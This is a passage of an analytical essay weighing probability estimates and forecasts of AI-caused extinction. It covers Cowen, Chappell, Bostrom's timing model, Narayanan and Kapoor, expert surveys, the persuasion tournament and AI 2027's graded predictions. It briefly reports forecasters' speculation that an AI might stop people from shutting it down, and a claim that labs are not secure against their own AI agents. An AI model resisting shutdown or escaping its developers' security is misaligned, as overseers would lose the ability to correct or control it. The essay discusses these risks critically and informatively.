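|---|---|---|---|
| They kill us, or they don't | 1 | 1 | 50% |
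| We divide the harmless visits | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| We divide the deadly visits | 99 | 1 | 99% |

The aliens are the same in every row. The last column relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because a die has six similar faces, but the possible futures of a starship or of AI aren't already divided into similar outcomes.

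The third reconstruction says that anyone who can't prove that AI will kill us has to treat the chance as zero. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the early weeks of Covid, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had done a study, so there was no evidence that it didn't spread either. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only when people have looked where they would probably have found evidence if the claim were true.

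### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander finished with his own rule that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives a different figure can't be relying on uncertainty alone and has to argue for it.

His rule has the same problem as counting scenarios. Take three statements about superintelligence: it will kill everyone, it will make everyone immortal, and it will do neither. Exactly one of them is true, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. If we claim total uncertainty about each and so give each 50%, they add up to 150%. We could give each a third instead, but that number comes from having listed three possibilities, and a different list would give a different number.

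Alexander can defend giving "bloxors are greeblic" a probability of 50%, because we don't know what either word means and have no more reason to believe the statement than its opposite. But we do know what "AI kills everyone" means. It describes one extreme outcome, and its opposite covers everything else that could happen, including futures in which a billion people die. We therefore can't treat the two as equally likely just because we don't know what superintelligence will do. That ignorance doesn't support 50% any more than it supports 1%.

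Alexander didn't use 50% for AI, so the mistake doesn't undermine his main point, that anyone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" should give a reason. He should also give one for his own estimate of 33%. In 2023 he said he had thought about the question a lot, which isn't a reason anyone else can check.

### Models and markets

Cowen later put the burden of proof on the other side, complaining in an interview that after about twenty years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a formal model of the danger that others could examine. That was too strong, since researchers such as Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had modelled when powerful AI might arrive and how quickly it might then improve. But those models don't address whether superintelligence would kill anyone. The power-seeking theorem covers one of the later steps in the argument, with the limits that Thorstad and Tarsney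 found.

By September 2026, Cowen was challenging people who feared AI to make predictions that investors could use. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) replied that people worried about safety had mostly given him optimistic advice about shares, and that buying Nvidia on their advice had paid off well. Their optimism about shares is consistent with their fears, because they expect AI to become extremely capable, which is good for companies that sell AI chips until the harm they fear occurs.

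Cowen asks why people who expect AI to cause doom don't bet on a market crash. An investor who does so borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. The bet makes money only if prices fall before extinction, so it would earn nothing if extinction came suddenly. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, an October episode of his podcast, Liron Shapira calculated that even a believer in doom could value shares at 20 times their yearly earnings. He conceded Cowen's point about interest rates.

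The argument about interest rates is that people who expect to be either dead or enormously rich in a few years have little reason to save. If most investors expected this, borrowers would have to offer them much higher rates. Interest rates are a fair test of what investors believe, but not a very sensitive one. A 10% chance of extinction in a decade is about 1% a year, which might add roughly one percentage point to long-term rates, and inflation or government borrowing can easily do as much. The challenge is also hard to reconcile with Cowen's agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of AI, investors can't either, so their calm is very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

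### Taking the plunge

Cowen argued separately for his second conclusion. An obvious objection is that nobody would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. Cowen replied that Americans had spent their lives in an unusual period of safety and slow technological change, which was ending whatever they did about AI. Since they would face radical uncertainty anyway, they might as well get something for it. He argued that more intelligence would bring immense benefits and could help with other existential risks. He added that America was ahead, and that waiting might mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He thought international cooperation was unrealistic, since countries could not even revive the World Trade Organization.

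This is a serious argument, but it relies on predictions. Cowen predicted that AI would help with other dangers, that an American lead would be good for the world, that China would carry on if America paused, and that diplomacy would fail. All four concern the medium-term effects of a radical technology, which he had said nobody could foresee. If forecasts of this kind can be reliable enough to justify going ahead, they can also be reliable enough to justify stopping.

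Mowshowitz kept the plane comparison and said that if told everyone would have to fly eventually, he would work on making planes safer before boarding one. He agreed that stasis was impossible, but this doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. Cowen's forecast about diplomacy has had mixed results so far. The heads of several leading American AI companies have called for a slowdown, which few people expected in 2023. But China rejected Amodei's version, according to a headline that Shapira linked to in October.

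### Chappell's minimal argument

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that caution requires very little knowledge. He was answering other philosophers who dismissed the risk. He often couldn't tell whether they thought it was negligible or thought we should ignore it even if it wasn't. His argument has four premises.

1. Humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing in principle prevents it and we shouldn't assume that politics will. We can't be confident that it is more than ten years away, and we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five.
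2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humans could gradually lose their power over the future.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, which call for urgent research and precautions. A 1% chance, within a decade, of building something that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as credible.

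He concluded that the risk from AI warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, and left open which ones.

The first premise drew the most objections. One commenter thought the chance for any decade was far below 1%, because language models could not recognise what they were unable to do and then learn to do it. The commenter also noted that Ada Lovelace had warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's planned computer, and that a general-purpose electronic computer took another century. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade when progress has surprised almost everyone and some experts think it is close. He added that a 1% chance is compatible with being 99% sure that progress will stall. Now that AI has solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for most of a century, a 1% chance within five years looks low.

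Another commenter complained that nobody could falsify such a figure. If the decade passes without superintelligence, someone who said 2% and someone who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right. That is true, but it is no reason to prefer the lower number.

Cowen would have trouble rejecting the second premise, that we can't be confident AI won't kill us, because a radical agnostic can't be confident about such outcomes. The premise doesn't require AI to be likely to kill us. Since Cowen also supports alignment research, he already accepts part of Chappell's conclusion. They might disagree only about how much caution is worthwhile, which the argument doesn't determine.

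### Very small chances of very large losses

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you give his story even one chance in a billion of being true, then by this method handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives on average, and he can always promise more. Most people conclude that the method is flawed, though philosophers disagree about where the flaw lies.

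Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that everyone dies. If its arrival had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%, which is also Noah Smith's estimate for superintelligence. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8 million expected deaths. That risk is worth some effort to reduce even without counting trillions of future people, and passengers would not board an airliner with a one in a thousand chance of crashing. The mugging objection is very weak against people whose estimates start at 1% or 10%, though it would be strong against someone who put the risk at one in a trillion and relied on the size of humanity's future to justify acting.

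### When caution might backfire

A better objection is that we don't know the effects of caution either. If a country paused AI development for ten years, safety researchers might use the time well. But a less careful country might take the lead, or cheaper chips might pile up and make progress more sudden when the pause ended. Nick Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret military projects, a worldwide apparatus of control and a temporary ban that nobody lifts.

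This may be a case of deep uncertainty, in which the evidence doesn't support any single probability or nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Some philosophers think a rational person should then use a range of probabilities. You might think, for example, that a pause could change the risk of extinction by anything from a three-point reduction to a two-point increase, in percentage points. One rule for such cases is to prefer an option only if it does better on every probability in your range. Here the rule favours neither the pause nor going ahead. A small piece of good news about the pause might not change this. If the range shifted to between a 3.1-point reduction and a 1.9-point increase, the pause could still either lower or raise the risk.

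Other rules don't require probabilities. Under one rule, you choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under another, you choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse you did than you could have done. The table applies both rules to a choice between building superintelligence now and waiting ten years. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent about 60 million ordinary deaths a year.

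| What the world is like | Deaths if we go ahead | Deaths if we wait |
|---|---|---|
| Building now kills everyone, but building later is safe | 8 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Building is safe now or later | 0 | 0.6 billion |
| Building now is safe, but waiting lets a reckless rival kill everyone | 0 | 8 billion |

If only the first two rows are possible, both rules favour waiting, because the worst result of waiting is 0.6 billion deaths and the worst result of going ahead is 8 billion. Adding the third row makes the worst results equal. It also raises the greatest regret from waiting to 8 billion, compared with 7.4 billion from going ahead, so the regret rule now narrowly favours going ahead. The advice changes however unlikely the third scenario is, so these rules, like the list of alien visits, depend on what somebody thought to include.

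We still have to ask whether the first row is likelier than the third. Decker (2026) takes something like the third row seriously in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and take more risks. He reports that Alexander also opposes asking companies to stop unilaterally, so someone can reject Cowen's reasoning without supporting an immediate stop. An agreement that also bound the rivals would make the third row less likely, but it would bring back Bostrom's worries about enforcement and permanent bans.

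Deep uncertainty weakens the case for some precautions more than others. A ten-year pause could go badly wrong. Paying people to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour could also backfire, for example by making everyone overconfident, but it is harder to see how it could do as much damage. A government that changes its mind can also stop paying. That is a reason to begin with precautions we can reverse, though they may not be enough.

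### The price of a year

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted the deaths that would occur while superintelligence was delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore rejected the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk, and instead compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

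Suppose that a year's delay costs 60 million lives among 8 billion people. That is 0.75% of everyone alive, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. (If there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone anyway, a fifth of those 60 million would not have been saved, and the figure falls to about 0.6.)

This sum assumes that AI would have prevented all the deaths from the day it arrived. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments need trials and take time to reach the whole world. If AI would have prevented only half of that year's deaths, the break-even figure halves. The sum also counts only people alive now, which leaves out the loss of everyone who might be born later.

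Smith could never justify a year's delay on these terms, because he puts the risk of extinction from superintelligence at 0.1%, and a year's work would have to remove 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, and thinks each year of safety work would remove a tenth of the remaining risk, would expect the first year to remove two points, which is more than enough to justify the delay.

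Bostrom's own models support less delay. In the simplest, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch of superintelligence would give them 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

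That model compares launching now with never launching. In a second model, safety work gradually lowers the risk, and life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. To match the 40 years that people have left, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40. But this implies that 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive would die in the first year, more than three times the number he gives elsewhere in the paper. People's chance of dying is actually low when they are young and rises with age, and about 1 in 133 of them die each year.

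The difference matters a great deal. The table starts with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Yearly death rate | Best delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40, as in Bostrom's model | about 8 months | about 19% |
| 1 in 133, roughly the present rate | about 11 years | about 6% |

The second delay is somewhat too long, because people would age while waiting and die at a higher rate. Even so, much of the urgency in the first row comes from a simplification about when people die, not from anything about AI.

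Bostrom also tried more complicated versions. In many of them it was best to move quickly until the technology existed and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers would learn most from studying the actual system. He wrote that his analysis did not on its own support any particular policy. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced his abstract without comment. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly favouring haste, a position he called abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom's and Häggström's descriptions of the paper are both fair, since a reader who remembers only the heart patient will probably come away in favour of speed.

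Critics in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* mostly objected to its counting only people now alive. One compared this to the outlook of someone willing to kill anybody who stopped them from living longer. Others pointed out that living people care about what happens after they die, and want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he was exploring one moral view, which he did not endorse all things considered, and that governments give little weight to people who won't be born for centuries. Several also asked why he hadn't compared superintelligence with ordinary research on ageing. He agreed that progress in that research would make it reasonable to wait longer for AI.

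Whom we count changes the answer more than any of the medical assumptions. If we include another 72 billion possible future people, extinction would mean losing 80 billion lives, and a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by only 0.075 percentage points. With enough future people, almost any reduction would justify the wait. But the delay would have to end, and *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a November essay by the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), argues that a pause would break investment momentum and that we might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy thinks is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Other dangers would also continue during a delay. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs them against the risk from AI and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

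All these calculations need an estimate of how much safer a year's work would make a superintelligence. Bostrom assumed a range of rates because nobody has measured one. Someone who thinks we can't put a probability on extinction will also doubt that we can say how much a year's work would lower it.

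## Narayanan and Kapoor against extinction probabilities

Anyone who wants to calculate how long to delay superintelligence needs a figure for the chance that it kills everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use such figures at all. They gave their reasons in July 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. (AI as Normal Technology is their newsletter, which they then called AI Snake Oil.)

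Narayanan and Kapoor objected to governments relying on these forecasts, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation. They didn't object to researchers making the forecasts or companies using them. You can ignore someone's odds on the Kentucky Derby, but a law against releasing AI models openly would seriously burden some people, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They thought a forecaster could answer a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

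### No past cases and no theory

Forecasters always use some judgement in choosing a reference class, as the argument over inventions and successor species showed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of your risk of a car accident might change by 20% depending on which other drivers the insurer counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. Reference classes are harder to find for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, said a Greek exit could still be compared with failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. Extinction by AI is much less like anything on record. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but we can learn little from these about whether someone will build a superintelligence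 and lose control of it.

Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects such a count to give a very low chance of extinction from current AI, but people are worried about future AI.

A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer with size and extrapolate to larger ones. Using data from nuclear tests and some physics, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because it concerns a purely physical system. For AI, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level system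 would need from guesses about how many calculations a brain performs. Even if we knew the exact amount, we would not know whether people could control the system. The power-seeking theorem addresses control, but its result is a count of reward functions, and nobody knows how to turn that count into a probability.

### Four ways to survive

Some researchers try to make the question easier by dividing it into parts. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive, and AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Scientific obstacles might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so.

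If each of the four has a 50% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

| Chance that each way of surviving fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |

The figures in the top and bottom rows of the first column differ by less than a factor of two, but the results differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody has a record of forecasts that could show whether 70% or 80% is the better figure for a ban on AI research, and changing 70% to 80% throughout nearly doubles the result. A forecaster who uses this method to report a 24% chance of doom can honestly claim only that the chance is probably somewhere between a few percent and well over 50%.

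Independence matters as much here as it did for the four premises of the argument for extinction. In the extreme case where the four ways of surviving always fail together, a 50% chance of each failing gives a 50% chance of doom rather than 6%.

The calculation is still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs fit together. A person who puts the chance of doom at 0.1%, as Noah Smith did, and considers the four about equally reliable and independent, must believe that each has about an 82% chance of working. If that seems too high for a ban on AI research, at least one of the others must have a higher chance than 82% to keep the chance of doom at 0.1%. The calculation shows a forecaster which beliefs to examine, though it doesn't produce a number that a government could defend to the public.

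Entering a range for each step is more honest than entering a single figure, but the result can then be summarised in very different ways. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used uncertain inputs and reached a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but preferred to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%. The risk is then more likely than not below 3%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 12.6%. Someone deciding whether to take the risk should use the 12.6% figure, nearly all of which comes from the case that seems less likely, as with the inventions and successor species.

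### What AI researchers say

Most of the numbers that politicians hear come from surveys. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The effect of the question's wording is itself a reason for caution. Respondents who were asked about AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median probability of 5%. Others, who were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from a human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The respondents presumably had no settled probability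 in mind and came up with one when asked.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and about 10% of the recipients replied. After the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%. The mean was 18%, because a minority gave very high answers.

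A low response rate leaves a lot of room for bias. Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. That is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and we don't know what most of the others think. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were too busy. Grace and colleagues had checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but such a check can use only what is known about people who didn't reply, such as where they work, and not their opinion of AI. Portfolio adds that the newer survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less.

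Critics also distrust the survey question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way the survey framed the danger and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also described by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer, which gives the critics some support. The samples differ, and someone can worry mostly about other things while thinking extinction possible. But people who sincerely believed they had a 10% chance of dying with everyone they knew would probably mention it more often, so many respondents to the main survey may have given numbers they would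 not act on.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that policymakers should ignore surveys of this kind, which seems too strong. The surveys are poor evidence of how likely extinction is, but they are decent evidence against critics' frequent claim that only a few people trying to promote their companies are worried.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with a track record of unusually accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts from various fields made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked alone at first and then in teams, with prizes for explaining their reasons well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the tournament defined extinction as AI reducing the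 world's population below 5,000, and catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humans within five years.

| Group and year asked | Outcome | By when | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | 5% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
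| AI experts, 2022 | catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | Hadshar |

The figures for AI experts come from only about 30 people. Their median for extinction was eight times that of the superforecasters, and the gap between individuals was much wider. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the institute's graph. The participants had spent months on the question and had been paid to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute later ran another experiment to find out why.

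Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons the teams gave, and found no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed. Doubters wrote that millions of people live in remote places and would take a lot of resources to kill, or that an AI might look for resources in space. Those who were worried wrote that an AI might try to stop anyone from shutting it down, or might cool the Earth so that computers would run better. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't object to such speculation, but thought the teams' was no better than anyone else's.

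Since nobody could check the long-range forecasts, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar reports that those who did this best were less worried about extinction. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave a median probability of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for the whole group. This might mean that better forecasters expect less danger, but the scores may reward familiarity with other forecasters. Superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often talk to one another.

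Yet the two groups were fairly close on what to do. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, or how to assign 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. People can evidently agree on what to do next even when their probabilities differ by a factor of eight, partly because they think so little is being spent already.

### Can anyone's record show whom to trust?

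Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not make a forecaster credible when no past cases or theory support the forecast, because skill in one field may not carry over to another. Someone who had called many elections correctly, for example, would not be credible on alien landings as a result. They add that an ordinary track record would hardly ever reveal that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks.

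To show this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first reports it exactly, while the second never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. The two answer different sets of questions, about events of every degree of likelihood. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

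These totals are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, and because most of the questions are about events that aren't rare. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A simpler test, for someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events, needs only 300 independent events of that kind. If each really had a 1% chance, the probability that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a habit of exaggerating small risks can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, although nobody has yet collected the right kind of records. Their other objection is harder to answer, because a forecaster who had proved very good at judging rare floods and bank failures might still be very bad at judging superintelligence.

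They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. These are fair suspicions. But Narayanan and Kapoor left aside the reasons why forecasters might be too optimistic, because they thought the burden of proof was on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That view is about who must justify a law, and it gives us no reason to think the true risk is lower than the estimates.

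### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting progress in AI, because such forecasts come true or fail often enough to show who is good at making them. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

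| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, which did well because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events.

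More recent AI forecasts have had the same fault. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. The researchers in AI Impacts' newest survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, less than two years after they answered, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Even Todd, who is more bullish about AI than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

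The direction of these errors does matter for the tournament's extinction figures. In a later survey, some participants gave their estimates again, assuming that cheap AI able to replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that these superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. By their own reasoning, superforecasters who now think such AI is much more likely should be more worried than they were in 2022. But the experts' figure is still six times as high when both groups assume that it arrives, so disagreement about the speed of AI explains only a small part of the gap.

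### AI 2027 against the calendar

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made forecasts in *AI 2027* that are unusually easy to check, because they described what they expected month by month and gave figures for AI companies' revenue, computing power and test scores. In their scenario, AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

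In February 2026 some of them graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, which moves superintelligence to the middle of 2029. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it allowed for a date as late as mid-2030.

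The grading lists hits and misses. The scenario correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users and that coding agents would begin to change programming. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. But the scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. The leading American companies were also much closer together than in the scenario, which put them three to nine months apart.

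By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become more confident, putting the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. The SWE-bench forecast had been one of the worst misses, so some of the improvement may come from the change in what they counted.

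They admitted to bad misses in the scenario's account of mid-2026. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them most of its attention, which doesn't seem to have happened. The scenario's leading American company also has good enough security to stop professional criminal gangs and disloyal employees. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI fall short of that standard because they are not yet secure against their own AI agents. These misses concern governments and institutions, whose behaviour we can't forecast by extrapolating a trend.

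Outside critics were harsher, at least at first. Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said in the same article that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true, and that real-world inertia would delay a complete change in society. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had helped with the scenario's timeline, had expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

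One dispute was about the grading itself. The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which progressed at 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how useful AI had been at the start. The explanation is reasonable, but research speed matters most to the scenario, and nobody can measure it well. Lifland and colleagues cite a trial in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. They also cite a survey of Anthropic's employees that put the figure at about 4, and Kokotajlo settled on 2.

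The forecasters' dates have moved both earlier and later. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029. By August, it was November 2027, assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Under the same assumption, Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would not happen until after October 2070. The three worked from the same data, but their medians for the most immediate step in the story differed by more than two years.

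Even so, the scenario has done better than most of its rivals. It was published when many people thought a date as early as 2027 was absurd, and events have since moved more slowly than it predicted but in roughly the same direction. Its revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it predicted annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

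### Why a good record on progress doesn't settle extinction

Besides the ending with the biological weapons, *AI 2027* has one in which people slow down, regain control and survive. This ending was written later, from roughly the same premises. The predictions that *AI 2027* got right about 2025 and 2026 therefore support both endings equally, and so would a perfect record up to the point where the endings branch.

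The tournament shows the same thing with more people. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions barely correlated with how likely they thought extinction was. There were good forecasters among both the more worried and the less worried, so we can't use their accuracy to decide which side deserves more weight.

This is what we should expect, because the argument for extinction needs four premises, and forecasts of test scores and revenue bear mainly on the first, that companies will build a superintelligence. They provide little evidence about whether it will be misaligned, whether its aims will be deadly or whether people could stop it. Progress forecasts are relevant to these other premises in one way, since faster progress leaves less time for safety research. But we would still have to know how much research is enough, and none of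 the graded predictions was about that.

More results won't help as much as we might hope. The next tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would count against both groups' forecasts, particularly the superforecasters', but it wouldn't show who was right about what such a system would do.

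### Normal technology, and an answer to it

In April 2025, the same month as AI 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that gave their newsletter its new name. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades, because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. They expected humans to remain in control, and recommended that governments make society more resilient instead of trying to stop anyone from building powerful AI.

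"AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", a reply posted on the AI 2027 team's site that July, argued that people had taken up chatbots much faster than earlier technologies. It also argued that AI research could speed up as AI did more of the work. If so, slow adoption by hospitals and government offices would matter much less, because an AI company can use its own systems without waiting for others to buy them.

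Events since then partly support both sides. Todd observes that there are still no large effects on employment or economic output, as most forecasters expected. But AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding agents became far more useful and popular within a few months. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI wrote practically all of the company's code. AI seems to have changed AI companies much more than the economy as a whole. That fits the scenario's claim that the most important changes would start inside those companies, but it doesn't show that these changes will lead to superintelligence.

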